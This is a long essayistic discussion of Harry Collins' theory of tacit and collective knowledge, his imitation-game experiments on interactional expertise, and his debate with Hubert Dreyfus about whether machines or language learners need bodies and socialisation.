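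In 2020 many governments specified how far apart people should stay, two metres in Britain. People still had to judge whether to step into the road to keep that distance, whether stepping aside would look considerate or insulting, and, later, whether everyone else had stopped following the rule.

Some rules hardly need this kind of judgement. Collins describes chess as a game with exhaustively defined rules. A bishop moves diagonally everywhere, and a program can follow that rule without any information about the players. But the rules don't cover whether to let a six-year-old take back a blunder.

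Open-ended rules also occur outside manners. Harrison, the laser builder, knew that his wires had to be short but didn't know what counted as short. In his review for the Polanyi Society, Lowney objects that Collins finds this open-endedness only in collective knowledge, whereas Polanyi also found it in crafts and perception. Collins' division can survive the objection, because physics eventually settled what "short" meant for the laser, and builders could then write down a maximum length. What counts as "too close" on a street depends only on people's reactions, which change.

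*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* suggests that Collins drew the wrong lesson from Wittgenstein, who wrote that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it. On this view, the endless list of rules appears only if we assume that people must work out what a rule means before they follow it. Mostly they just carry on as they learned to. If so, we need not suppose that people have a hidden store of knowledge behind every rule, though a machine would still have to learn to carry on as they do. Collins replied to this and other articles in *Refining the Tacit* (2013). He began by saying that he had no technical training in philosophy but had taken Wittgenstein's later work as a model from the start of his career.

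### The baker and the loaf

Collins uses the work of a master baker to show how collective knowledge mixes with other kinds. The management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi had described how developers of a bread-making machine drew out the unstated knowledge involved in kneading and built it into a mechanism. Collins objects that they treat all tacit knowledge as something people simply haven't stated yet. An appendix to his book goes through the baker's work in detail. Collins told his reviewers that machines can take over much of this work but can't judge how imperfect a finished loaf can be and still be acceptable.

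Whether a loaf is good depends on who will eat it. A nearly black crust is a fault in a sandwich loaf, but some people who buy sourdough ask for one. Large holes are a good sign in ciabatta but a nuisance when spreading honey on toast. During the Second World War, people in Britain ate a greyish "national loaf" that few would have chosen before the war.

A factory can automate part of this judgement by using a camera to reject every loaf darker than a certain shade. Somebody still has to choose the shade and change it when tastes change. A program could adjust the shade based on sales, but it would detect a change in taste only after customers had started buying differently. Collins' claim therefore seems right about where the standard comes from, but less secure about whether a machine could keep up with it.

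Lowney objects to separating the baker's judgement of the loaf from the work of her hands. He says that, for Polanyi, the body and the customs of a craft contribute to judgement at every stage. For example, a baker who feels that her dough has gone slack on a humid morning might turn it into focaccia. If it sells, she may keep making it, and her handling of the dough will have helped to change what counts as good bread in that street. Lowney also asks whether the body or the culture determines the right next chord in improvised jazz. Collins replies that most activities involve all three kinds of tacit knowledge. This allows for these examples but doesn't quite address the point that manual practice can help create a standard. If Lowney is right, a robot that only kneads to order will always follow standards that other people have set.

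### Groups within groups

Bakers, their customers and their grandmothers may have different standards for bread, so a society can't have a single sense of what is appropriate. Collins deals with this through what he calls the fractal model of society, in which a society consists of groups within groups. A fractal is a shape whose parts resemble the whole. His example is a cauliflower, whose florets consist of smaller florets.

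The top level contains what nearly everyone in a society learns, including its native language, moral code and sense of what is clean or dirty. Lower levels contain the knowledge of groups such as scientists, plumbers, Christians, parents and bird spotters, and of smaller groups within them. Scientists, for example, include physicists, a few of whom study gravitational waves. A person can belong to many groups at the same level. Children acquire most of the top level at home and more specialised knowledge at school, and adults acquire the most specialised knowledge in higher education or at work. Collins thinks that people enter groups at every level by the same process, socialisation, whether they are becoming English or becoming plumbers.

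People who merely share a trait don't form a group in this sense. Collins gives the examples of people with brown hair and people who wear shoelaces, who share no tacit understanding that a newcomer would need to acquire. A blond man could pass as brown-haired in a written exchange by lying about his hair. He would find it much harder to convince a nurse that he was a nurse, because she could ask about things that nurses take for granted.

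Collins believes that AI researchers too readily assume the brain makes knowledge, when it mostly extracts knowledge from the groups around it. He compares a person to a thermometer, whose reading depends on the liquid it is in. The comparison works for a child of Italian parents who grows up in Glasgow and sounds Glaswegian, but it works less well for people who reject their upbringing, because a thermometer can only take on the temperature of the liquid around it.

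If knowledge is spread over so many groups, a machine might acquire some of it without the rest. It might handle everyday politeness well and still misjudge which claims gravitational-wave physicists take seriously.

### The case against machines

Collins' argument that machines can't acquire collective knowledge has three premises:

1. Anyone who performs a polimorphic action, such as greeting a colleague, needs a current sense of what is appropriate.
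2. That sense comes only from socialisation.
3. No machine is socialised.

It follows that no machine can perform polimorphic actions. If a machine appears to greet people properly, Collins would expect that someone has chosen the occasion for it or is overlooking its mistakes.

In the preface to his 2010 book, Collins defines polimorphic actions as those that only a person who understands the social context can carry out successfully. Taken literally, this wording makes the first premise nearly true by definition. A machine that said the right thing on every occasion for a year would still not have greeted anybody, because it isn't a person. The argument would then depend on the meaning of "greeting" rather than on what machines can do.

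Collins evidently means to claim more than this. Lowney quotes him calling his division of tacit knowledge a "hostage to fortune", a claim that evidence could prove false. As Lowney reads him, Collins would accept that a machine had tacit knowledge if it could respond fluently to language in ways that no lookup table or fixed procedure could provide. On this reading, the first premise is only that the machine's behaviour must change appropriately with the situation, which is plausible. Customers accept a shop door that plays a recorded welcome because they expect so little of it, but an assistant who welcomed forty people in exactly the same tone would soon worry them.

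Lowney doubts, though, that fluency in a language covers everything Collins includes in collective knowledge. He suggests treating linguistic knowledge as a separate kind and reserving "collective knowledge" for something closer to what Aristotle called phronesis, or practical wisdom, which is the ability to judge what to do in a particular situation when no rule settles it. Fluent speakers can still misjudge what to say, for example at a funeral, so a machine that passed a test of language might also lack good judgement.

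The argument about rules gives the second premise some support. If nobody can write the rules down, programmers can't supply them, and socialisation is the only way people are known to acquire a sense of what is appropriate. But this doesn't rule out another way for machines. People learned chess from other people, but neural networks became better at it by playing against themselves. Self-driving cars now cope with traffic that Collins expected them to be unable to handle. Perhaps driving requires less social knowledge than he thought, or other drivers make allowances for the cars, or engineers found another way to supply what the cars needed. Each explanation weakens the inference that machines must learn as people do.

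The third premise describes the machines of a particular time. It was easy to accept in 2010, but by 2024 language models had led Collins to qualify it. Even in 2010 he said only that polimorphic actions would remain inexplicable "for now and the foreseeable future", and that engineers would have to solve "the socialization problem" before they could build machines that mimic them. So the argument, as he states it, leaves open whether engineers can solve that problem.

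### Whether people share anything

Collins' view that individuals borrow this knowledge from the group assumes that the group has it. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, the philosopher Stephen Turner (2013) argues that Collins confuses "collective" with "social". People correct, imitate and talk to each other, but Turner thinks these social facts don't show that the group possesses anything further.

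*Tacitness in Practice Theory* (2013), a chapter by Turner, argues that even if each person needs some unstated knowledge to communicate, it doesn't follow that they all have the same knowledge. This challenges the common argument that people must share a framework because they could not communicate without one. Giving everyone the same knowledge would take a process that Turner calls "little short of magical", because it would have to copy the knowledge into many heads far more accurately than ordinary instruction does, and people often misunderstand instructions.

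He thinks individual habits can explain the same facts. People try things, others respond, and each person develops habits that work well enough with everyone else's. People may behave similarly for different reasons. For example, two commuters may stand equally far from strangers on a platform, one because his mother taught him that crowding people is rude and the other because she hates strangers' breath. If everyone started wearing masks, she might move closer while he stayed where he was.

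Some similarities between people's habits may also come from the objects they use. Turner's example is American Indians who became skilled riders but perhaps learned little or nothing from European horsemanship. A horse's back and temper limit how anyone can ride it, so riders who never met could develop similar habits.

The death of a language is a difficult case for both accounts. The last native speaker of Eyak, an Alaskan language, died in 2008. For years she had almost nobody to borrow the language from, yet she could still speak it, as Turner would predict. Collins could answer that hardly anyone was left to correct her use of a word or pick up a new one from her. Both points seem right, because a speaker can keep a language through habit, but its standards and changes depend on other people.

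Collins knows that talk of collective knowledge makes some readers uneasy. Turner's *Introduction* (2014) to the collection *Understanding the Tacit* reports that Collins offers an account for "the ontologically bashful". Turner takes this to mean readers who don't want to accept a collective consciousness of the kind the sociologist Émile Durkheim described. Collins' later comparison of societies to tins of paint is also meant for these readers. It doesn't explain how anyone could copy the knowledge exactly, but Collins may not need exact copies. The woman who returned to Lisbon was out of date because people there now spoke differently, whether or not any two of them had the same thing in their heads.

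Turner's account still makes learning seem less difficult for a machine. The machine would have no common object to find and would only need habits that fit people's habits, even if its inner workings were quite unlike theirs. The account also weakens Collins' answer to Taber, that a programmer couldn't extract the knowledge from any one person because it belongs to the collective. If the knowledge consists of many people's habits, a machine might learn it by collecting evidence from many people. But both accounts imply that the machine would need a lot of evidence and would have to keep collecting it as the habits changed.

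### What happens when somebody states a piece of it

People put some collective knowledge into words. Visitors to Japan may read in a guidebook that they shouldn't tip, which a waiter in Tokyo may never have needed to say. In *Collins's taxonomy of tacit knowledge*, Soler and Zwart (2013) recommend specifying for whom and when knowledge is tacit or explicit. The advice about tipping is explicit for a visitor who has just read it but may be tacit for the waiter.

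Soler and Zwart also suggest that knowledge could change from one of Collins' kinds to another, a possibility they say he did not consider. In an office, for example, everyone may know without being told which emails to copy to the manager. Once a colleague explains this to a newcomer, it looks much like relational knowledge. The main difference may be how long the explanation remains useful. The maximum length for the laser's wires is still good advice, but the office custom may end when the next manager arrives. A machine could therefore acquire many pieces of collective knowledge by being told them, but somebody would have to update it as customs changed.

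They also point out that tacit knowledge that is both individual and intellectual seems to have no place in Collins' scheme. A mathematician who has worked alone for years may be able to tell that an approach will fail without knowing why. No group has this knowledge, and it isn't a physical skill. Collins could call it somatic because it depends on her brain, but that would group it with physical skills such as riding a bicycle.

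*When Tacit is Not Tacit Enough* argues that what Collins calls tacit either isn't truly tacit or isn't tacit enough. Heidegger distinguished between using a thing and examining it as an object. A carpenter hammering a shelf together attends to the shelf, and may notice the hammer only when its head comes loose. One could use this distinction to argue that relational and somatic knowledge aren't truly tacit, since people could eventually describe them. Collective knowledge would then not be tacit enough, because Collins treats it as a substance that a society holds, whereas people experience it only in what they do.

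Turner's chapter describes two philosophers with broadly Heideggerian views, Theodore Schatzki and Joseph Rouse, who deny that practices are hidden causes of behaviour. They think a practice consists partly in what counts as correct within it and in how things matter to its participants. Schatzki also holds that people can coordinate their actions without having exactly the same understanding, which avoids Turner's problem about copying. If Schatzki and Rouse are right, a machine to which nothing mattered might behave appropriately without taking part in the practice. This is a serious objection to saying that the machine understands a greeting, but it doesn't show that the machine would get any particular greeting wrong.

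### The social as an unexplained explainer

Collins calls his position Social Cartesianism because, much as Descartes separated minds from the material world, he separates human social life from everything else, including animals, machines and the workings of the human body. Lowney objects that this makes the social appear without precedent, since nothing on the mechanical side of the division leads up to it. He prefers Polanyi's view that new levels of organisation emerge in nature, so that physics can't fully explain a living thing and biology can't fully explain a language. He warns that without such levels, people may come to see the social either as something like a spirit or as a mechanism that science will eventually reduce to physics.

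Collins admits that he can't explain the social. He compares it to gravity in Newton's time, which nobody could see, touch or smell but which had obvious effects. He says that, "not being a genius", he only uses the social to explain other things. This is why he says that people can't make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee".

The comparison with gravity is less helpful to his case against machines. Newton couldn't say what gravity was, but he had a law that gave its strength at any distance. Collins has no such law of socialisation. He can't say how much of it a learner needs, or whether the essential part is conversation, correction, growing up in a family or wanting other people's approval. An engineer therefore can't work out from his second premise whether some of these would be enough without the others. This hardly mattered in 2010, because machines had none of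 them. Since then, language models have learned from an enormous amount of human conversation and their trainers have corrected them, though they have not grown up in a family.

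## Interactional expertise: talking about work one cannot do

Collins can't say which parts of socialisation a learner needs, but he thinks a newcomer to a group can skip its practical work, provided they take part in its conversation for a long time. He came to this view partly through his fieldwork. From the mid-1990s he spent about ten years going to the meetings of physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that events such as colliding stars produce. He couldn't do their calculations or help build their detectors, but he found he could discuss the physics with them over dinner.

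Collins uses the term interactional expertise for the ability to talk and judge like a practitioner, which a person can have without being able to do the practical work. Contributory expertise is the ability to do that work. Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, places interactional expertise between knowledge that people can state and bodily skill. Most practitioners have both kinds of expertise, since someone who builds detectors can usually talk about them too. A coach who never played the sport may have only the interactional kind.

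### "Language contains practice"

Collins explains this by saying that "language contains practice". People who do a job talk about it constantly, and their talk reflects what they have learned by doing it. For example, a waiter who has never cooked but has worked in the same restaurant for years has often heard the cooks shout that a risotto is "dying", but has never heard them say it about soup. He has learned from such remarks, and from what the cooks don't bother to say, which dish to carry out first when two are ready.

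Collins (2020) claims in *Interactional Imogen* that a fluent outsider's practical judgements can be as good as a practitioner's. *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), which he wrote with his Cardiff colleague Robert Evans, goes further. Its "strong interactional hypothesis" is that someone who has only talked about the work could, in principle, become indistinguishable from a full practitioner in any test that uses language alone. Collins and Evans offer this as a bold conjecture for others to try to refute. Hubert Dreyfus rejected the whole idea because he thought nobody could understand a practice without being able to do it.

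An argument from 2000 illustrates the level of expertise Collins means. He was talking to Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, the American observatory that later made the first detection of gravitational waves. LIGO measures tiny changes in the distance between mirrors at the ends of 4-kilometre tubes. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reached the low level of noise LIGO needed, and that the longer tubes would provide the rest of the sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which builds up more light inside the detector. It hadn't, but LIGO would have to, so Collins suggested that the new arrangement might introduce noise that had never appeared in the prototype. Barish agreed that it might, but said that such noise could be dealt with through hard work and was not a fundamental problem.

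Collins was drawing on the arguments of a disaffected LIGO scientist, which is how an interactional expert would be expected to learn. The exchange shows that Collins could find the weak point in an expert's argument and ask about it, which is harder than using the right vocabulary. It doesn't show that his judgement was better than Barish's, since LIGO did eventually reach its design sensitivity.

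### Specialists and managers

Collins' main argument for interactional expertise is that specialists could not work together without it. In gravitational-wave physics, each person can do only one specialised job, or perhaps two. One may design the mirrors' suspensions while another writes programs that search the data for signals. The programmer still has to know what kinds of disturbance the suspensions let through and which of them the designer could realistically remove. She has never built a suspension, so Collins concludes that she learned this by talking to people who have.

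If that is right, most of what any specialist understands about the field is interactional expertise. An outsider who became fluent in the field's language without practising anything would lack only the specialist's one practical skill. Collins and Evans apply the same reasoning to scientists who review each other's papers and grant applications, and to men and women, who manage to live together although neither can experience everything the other does.

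Managers of large projects are one example. Gary Sanders was the project manager of LIGO and later of a telescope with a 30-metre mirror. He decided how other people should do technical work that he did not do himself. Collins thinks Sanders could do this because he was fluent in the language of the people he managed.

But Sanders had trained as a particle physicist, and the programmer and the suspension designer probably took many of the same courses. They may understand each other partly because they have done similar work, not only because they have talked. Collins and Evans call experience carried over from another field "referred expertise", and they admit it is unclear whether managers rely on this or on interactional expertise alone. Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of their book *Rethinking Expertise*, argues that a physicist from another field would referee a gravitational-wave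 paper better than a fluent sociologist would. So the division of labour shows that people can understand a job they haven't done, but not that they could understand it without having done anything like it.

### Passing as a physicist

Collins was a better test case than Sanders because he had no physics degree. He took part in an imitation game, in which a judge questions a real member of a group and a pretender and tries to tell them apart. Alan Turing based his test of machine intelligence on a parlour game of this kind, in which men and women pretended to be each other.

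A gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions, which another physicist from the field and Collins answered by email. One question was about two types of detector, a metal bar that rings when a wave passes and a pair of mirrors whose separation changes. The questioner asked whether each would keep moving after the wave had gone. Both men answered that the bar would but the mirrors would not.

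Nine more gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports that seven couldn't tell which, and two thought Collins was the physicist. UPI's *Faking it for physicists* (2006) gave the same figures, based on an item in *Nature* by Jim Giles. Blog posts by two physicists gave a different count. In *Another hoax in physics?*, Rivelles (2006) wrote that seven judges chose Collins, one chose the physicist and one was undecided. *An Enthusiastic Amateur is Worse Than Any Pro* (Orzel, 2006) also has seven choosing Collins.

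On either count, at most one judge in nine recognised the real physicist. If the bloggers are right, though, the judges noticed a difference between the two sets of answers and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Orzel reports that they preferred Collins because he used no mathematics, whereas the physicist's technical language sounded like somebody trying too hard. Collins' success would then be partly due to style, even though the organisers had edited out its obvious signs.

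The organisers also banned mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised the respondent's doctorate. Physics World objects to the ban on mathematics. Collins and Evans had argued that many physicists don't need mathematics, but an experimental gravitational-wave physicist told the reviewer that it was central to his work. The ban was reasonable if the aim was to test whether Collins could follow and join in the physicists' discussions, but it meant the game could not show whether he understood the field as deeply as they did.

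Orzel thought that almost anyone could have passed after enough reading and talking to people in the field. A second game, in 2015, gives some idea of how much is enough. A Cardiff physicist set eight new questions for Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins' work. Markers gave each answer 1 to 4 points without being told who had written it, so totals could range from 8 to 32.

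| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists outside the subject | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 | 28 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 19 | 11 |

The astronomers who did best had attended seminars on gravitational waves, read papers for review committees and followed popular articles. But the astronomers as a group did hardly better than the social scientists, so some reading and listening, even added to a career in physics, was not enough. This also weakens Physics World's point about referred expertise, although the astronomers might well have been better than Collins at checking a calculation.

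The social scientists who marked the answers could barely tell the groups apart, which suggests that people need expertise to recognise it. But when Collins later asked two physicists from other specialties to mark the answers, one gave the gravitational-wave physicists 25 and Collins only 19. Collins finds this puzzling and suspects that style played a part. So few people took part that it is hard to conclude more.

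### Colour, pitch and sight

One sociologist's success might be due to talent, so Collins and Evans also tested whole groups. If interactional expertise comes from conversation, people who have spent their lives hearing another group talk should be able to pass as members of it, and people who haven't should fail. In 2006 they published experiments on colour blindness and perfect pitch with Rodrigo Ribeiro and Martin Hall, who wrote the software for playing the game online, as Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game* explains.

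Colour-blind people grow up surrounded by talk about colour. They hear that a tie clashes with a shirt, that a banana is too green to eat, and that somebody went red with embarrassment. If they call a brown jumper green, somebody corrects them. By adulthood they can say most of what other people say about colour, without seeing it the same way.

Perfect pitch is the ability to name a note on hearing it, without another note for comparison. It is rare, and most people hardly ever hear those who have it discuss it with one another. If a judge asked what it is like to sing from a printed score when the choir has drifted down a semitone, most people would have to guess. Some singers with perfect pitch find the drift very uncomfortable, because they read one note and hear another. People with perfect pitch hear everyone else talk about music all the time, so they should find it easy to pretend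 that they don't have it.

Slides from the Cardiff School of Social Sciences, for a talk by Collins at the California Institute of Technology, give the results as identification ratios. The ratio is the number of right guesses minus wrong ones, divided by the total number of verdicts. A ratio of 0 means the judges did no better than chance, and 1 means they were always right. If every judge makes a guess, 0.33 means about two-thirds guessed correctly.

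| | Pretender used to hearing the other group talk | Pretender not used to it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.05 (colour-blind, posing as colour-sighted) | 0.33 (colour-sighted, posing as colour-blind) |
| Pitch | 0.00 (with perfect pitch, posing as without) | 0.73 (without perfect pitch, posing as with) |
| Sight | 0.13 (blind, posing as sighted) | 0.86 (sighted, posing as blind) |

The difference in each pair is unlikely to be due to chance. Judges could barely detect colour-blind pretenders (0.05) but usually caught people pretending to have perfect pitch (0.73). Colour-sighted people posing as colour-blind did better than the other unprepared pretenders, perhaps because about one man in twelve is colour-blind and most people have heard a friend or relative talk about it.

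Collins and Evans expected the later experiment with blind people to show where their hypothesis broke down. Judges gave 56 verdicts on blind people posing as sighted, and right guesses outnumbered wrong ones by only 7. In just 14 verdicts on sighted people posing as blind, right guesses outnumbered wrong ones by 12.

In one game, a sighted judge asked how accurately a person could tell whether a tennis ball had landed on the line or just outside it. The blind pretender answered that players often aren't level with the line, and that even a line judge couldn't see a gap of one millimetre. Four other judges later read the whole conversation, and their comments suggest they split evenly. One thought this answer had revealed that he was blind, while another thought he knew details about the electronic line-calling system that no audio news service would have reported.

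A low ratio doesn't always mean that the pretender knew a lot, because the judge may have asked poor questions, a criticism Ribeiro later made with F. P. A. Lima. Colour-blind people know that others wrongly think they read traffic lights only by the position of the lamps, so a colour-blind judge can ask about traffic lights and wait for the mistake. A colour-sighted judge has rarely had to think about what makes colour vision distinctive. In *A thousand words is worth a picture*, Collins and Evans (2016) accept that judges affect the result, but reply that the pretender must still give plausible answers. They add that the colour-blind judges must have learned what other people believe about them through conversation, which is itself interactional expertise. Both replies seem fair, but they leave it unclear how much of each difference comes from the pretenders and how much from the judges.

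### Whether it helps to be there

Ribeiro and Lima's main objection, in *The value of practice* (2016), is that people who seem to have learned from talk have usually also learned from being where the work is done. Ribeiro, who had studied under Collins and Evans and later worked with Dreyfus, distinguishes between learners who only talk with practitioners, those who can also see the work, and those who do it. He and Lima argue that each group reaches a different level of understanding. Their evidence includes trainees who found it helpful to visit their future workplace. They say there is "not a single example" of interactional expertise acquired purely through talk. Collins is not a counterexample, because he had visited every detector he wrote about.

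Collins and Evans answer that being physically present is an efficient way to learn but may not be necessary. The trainees' courses were not designed to test how far conversation alone could take them. A tourist visiting a LIGO site, as Collins did, would see concrete covers stretching into the distance, steel tubes and a control room full of screens, most of which Collins didn't understand either. The benefit of visiting was the company of people who would talk to him.

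One of these visits did teach him something physical. At TAMA, a Japanese detector, his host told him that many people blamed its unexplained noise on stray light bouncing off the inside of the tubes. The host said they were wrong, because you could knock or shake a tube without changing the detector's output. Collins later heard Sanders repeat the stray-light explanation at a conference and talked him out of it by describing the shaken tube. Collins can't remember whether he shook the tube himself or only heard about it, and Sanders certainly hadn't shaken it.

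The story shows how easily people can learn a physical fact through conversation, and a reader who has never seen a beam tube can follow the reasoning. But following one argument is much easier than becoming fluent in a field, and Sanders was already fluent. So was Francis Halzen, a theoretical physicist who directed IceCube, a neutrino detector buried in the ice at the South Pole. Halzen had never been to the Pole, but he often visited the laboratory near his university that was building the equipment, and he told Collins that he went there to talk to the engineers.

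The blind pretenders are better evidence, because they could not have learned about tennis by watching adults play it. They had lost their sight in early childhood, and the judges could ask only about adult life. The results suggest that people can learn to talk about seeing without being able to see. However, blind people live among sighted people and share meals, journeys and arguments with them, so the results don't show that talk would be enough for a learner with no other contact. Collins and Evans admit that it is very hard to find anyone who has learned from language alone, though language models may now come closer than any person does.

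### What talk cannot supply

Collins agrees that nobody learns to ride a bicycle or build a detector by talking about it. A waiter may know when a risotto is ready and still ruin one if he has to cook it. A person with only interactional expertise therefore depends on somebody else to do the work.

Such a person also depends on practitioners for the language. People who had only talked and never played could not have invented the language of tennis, because there would have been no tennis to talk about. Collins and Evans therefore call interactional expertise "parasitical", and they expect it to become distorted or wither if the speaker loses touch with practitioners.

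This had started to happen to Collins by the time of the second game, when he was going to only about one physics meeting a year. One question was what noise a detector would avoid if engineers built it underground. Collins answered that it would avoid the changing gravitational pull of air moved by the wind. When he marked the physicists' different answers, he thought they were all wrong. His answer had been correct ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that the air had little effect and that tiny ripples in the ground were a more serious problem.

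Collins thought he could have corrected technical mistakes like this in a short conversation, but that relearning whose opinions to trust would take years. In the first two days after LIGO detected its first gravitational wave, in September 2015, he saved emails about it from 45 people. He knew only about 20 of them even slightly, whereas a few years earlier he would have known about 40. He often couldn't tell how seriously to take emails from the people he didn't know.

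## Collins and Dreyfus on whether language needs a body

Collins and Hubert Dreyfus argued in print and over many friendly hours at conferences from the early 1990s until Dreyfus died in 2017. Both believed that intelligence depends on tacit knowledge that nobody can acquire from formal instructions. Dreyfus thought people acquire it by using their bodies, while Collins thought they acquire it mainly by living and talking with other people. Collins recalls that Dreyfus thought there must be something strange about gravitational-wave physics if Collins could pass as a physicist without practising it. For most of that time, neither could point to anything that spoke fluently without a body, so they argued using examples such as chairs, lions and a disabled woman called Madeleine.

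### Dreyfus' argument

Dreyfus published "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent" in 1967 and expanded the argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Some AI researchers were scornful. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, made fun of the claim that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots now play it well, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on speed. Applied to language, it has three premises:

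1. Concepts such as "chair" get their sense from what people do with their bodies.
2. Nobody can grasp a practice without being able to engage in it.
3. A computer without a body can't engage in these practices.

Such a computer might therefore produce the word "chair" in the right places, but it would not understand it.

Dreyfus used the example of a chair in 1979, in an introduction that also appears in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). A chair is something to sit on only because people get tired and their legs bend in a certain way. If our knees bent backwards, as a flamingo's appear to, the same object might be a plant stand. Understanding chairs also includes knowing how to get out of a deck chair and how to sit at a job interview. Dreyfus thought no list of features could replace this know-how, since even "something one can sit on" also fits saddles, thrones and toilets.

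The second premise comes from Dreyfus's account of perception, which draws on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. Someone who reaches for a glass of water and drinks milk by mistake for a moment tastes neither, because her body was ready for water. Once she thinks of milk, she can tell whether it is fresh or sour. Dreyfus concluded that people start with a rough expectation of the whole and then fill in the details, whereas a computer had to build the whole from details. The expectation also carries over from one sense to another. A person who knows a rough surface by hand can recognise it with a foot, or by looking, without comparing two lists of features. Dreyfus suggested that speaking might be a similar bodily skill, and that speakers use words much as a blind man uses a cane, attending to what it touches and not to the cane.

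He thought this was also how people notice what is relevant. In an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor, a man who bets on horses reads in the obituaries that a jockey's mother has died, and for once he bets against the form. Nobody had told him that obituaries matter to racing. A computer that had to check every fact about the jockey would also have to consider that the jockey's second cousin had just become a dogcatcher. Taylor adds that a gambler who has ridden horses has a much finer sense of what might go wrong, but that even a "city-bred gangster" knows something about straining to win. This makes the second premise a matter of degree, and much more plausible than the view Collins attributes to Dreyfus, that only a virtuoso can understand a practice.

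Dreyfus's case for a body rested partly on the seeming lack of an alternative. Computers in 1972 needed explicit facts and rules, and he argued that nobody could write down enough of them. People, in his view, escape this "infinite task" because they have bodies. He accepted that engineers might one day build an artificial agent with a body, if its parts were sufficiently like a human being's. His argument didn't cover machines that learn from what people with bodies have said. By 1992 he had welcomed neural networks, but he still wondered whether their early successes would generalise.

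### Madeleine

Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, was then trying to write down all the facts people take for granted, such as that when the president is in Washington, his left foot is there too. A television series on computing contrasted interviews with Lenat and Dreyfus. Dreyfus claimed that intelligence needs a body, and Lenat's side cited Madeleine as a counterexample. She was a patient whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks had described in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985). She had been blind from birth, used a wheelchair and could not use her hands, even to read braille. She had learned about the world from conversation and from books people read to her, and she spoke fluently and intelligently. Lenat concluded that a computer without a human body could do the same.

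Dreyfus replied that Madeleine "is certainly not like a computer". She had emotions and could feel pain. Her body had an inside and an outside, and people moved it around in the world. She also had a lifetime's practice at dealing with people. All this could help her imagine what she heard about, and Sacks had described her imagination as full of other people's images. Sacks also found that her hands could feel normally even though she had never used them, which supports Dreyfus too. At sixty she reached for a bagel left slightly out of reach, and she later took up sculpture, but she was already fluent before she did either.

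Dreyfus also took an example from Lenat to show how much readers rely on imagination. In "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it", "it" means the dog. If Mary instead presses her nose up against "it", the word means the window. Dreyfus thought readers settle this by imagining themselves in front of the glass. In 2020 Collins cited a similar puzzle as still beyond computers, in which a trophy won't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big or too small. Language models now solve such puzzles easily. People may well use their imagination to solve them, but evidently a system can do so without a body.

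Dreyfus' reply works against Lenat's project, since nobody had taught Madeleine by entering facts into a database. It also weakens Dreyfus' second premise, because Madeleine could talk about practices she had never engaged in. Dreyfus says she needed a body that could feel and be moved for this, not one that could cook or play tennis.

### Chairs and talking lions

In *Embedded or embodied?*, a review of Dreyfus' book, Collins (1996) accepted many of the book's arguments and predictions but found three essential faults. In later years he pressed the objection that Dreyfus confused what a community needs with what each member needs. English has the word "chair" because most English speakers can sit down and like to. A man who has never been able to sit can still learn the word from them, and he can learn that a guest shouldn't take the chair at the head of the table. Collins wrote that such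 a person only has to "share the form of life of those who can sit down".

Wittgenstein remarked that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. Dreyfus explained this by the lion's body, which gives it a different world of activity and so different concepts. Collins explained it by the lion's company, since nearly all its friends have lions' bodies and interests. He imagined a lion cub with the potential for conversation growing up in a human family. Dreyfus would expect the cub never to understand what a chair is, because it lacks a human body. Collins expected it to talk about chairs as we do "in spite of its funny legs". He also thought a human baby brought up by talking lions would learn their language.

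Nobody can carry out this test. The closest anyone has come is the imitation games in which blind people passed as sighted. Their results favour Collins, at least for people who lack only one sense.

Collins accepted Dreyfus' first premise for a community but rejected his second for its members. A computer might then learn the language of people with bodies if it could take part in their conversation, though Collins did not think taking part would be easy. In *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, Collins (2008) predicted that no machine would pass a well-designed Turing test until somebody found a way to embed it in social life. He said that nobody had any idea how to do this, but that the machine would probably need no more than a minimal body.

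### How minimal a body can be

The philosopher Evan Selinger thought Collins had dismissed the body too quickly. In *On interactional expertise* (2004), Selinger and Mix argued that Collins misunderstood what it is to have a body, and that his sociological perspective made the mistake worse. They also accused him of treating the body as merely the sum of its parts, a charge Collins answered in *The trouble with Madeleine* (2004). If a body is only the sum of its parts, Madeleine had little of one, because she lacked the use of her eyes, legs and hands. But she could still be hungry, turn towards a voice and feel somebody lift her out of bed, and a child may learn words such as "up" from experiences like these.

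In *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (2007), an exchange between Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, Selinger challenged Collins to show how something with no body could become fluent in any language. Collins admitted that he had proved less than he had thought. But he said that Selinger's argument required only a "vestigial" body, and that it was more useful to ask how far the ability to become socialised declines as the body becomes more minimal. This question can be studied, unlike the question of whether bodies matter. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months, learned English through the palm of her hand, so people can apparently learn a language without much of what a body normally provides.

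Dreyfus thought that both of them had a point but that Collins still overlooked the bodily engagement needed for full understanding. Collins reports that Dreyfus went as far as claiming that nobody could coach a sport well without having played it at the highest level. That is hard to believe, since Arrigo Sacchi never played football professionally yet coached AC Milan to the European Cup in 1989 and 1990. Sacchi had played as an amateur, however, so his success doesn't show whether someone who had never played could have done the same.

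The claim about coaches also fits badly with Dreyfus and Selinger's defence of Madeleine's case. They said she could understand so much because she had feelings, a sense of orientation and experience of movement. As Collins points out, coaches who have never played have all of these too. Selinger suggested that people with bodies can extrapolate from one activity to another. Collins answered that without limits on this, anyone who could do one thing would understand everything, and there would be no specialists. But such limits seem easy to imagine. A rower will probably understand what a cyclist says about exhaustion, but rowing won't help her follow a chess player's account of an endgame.

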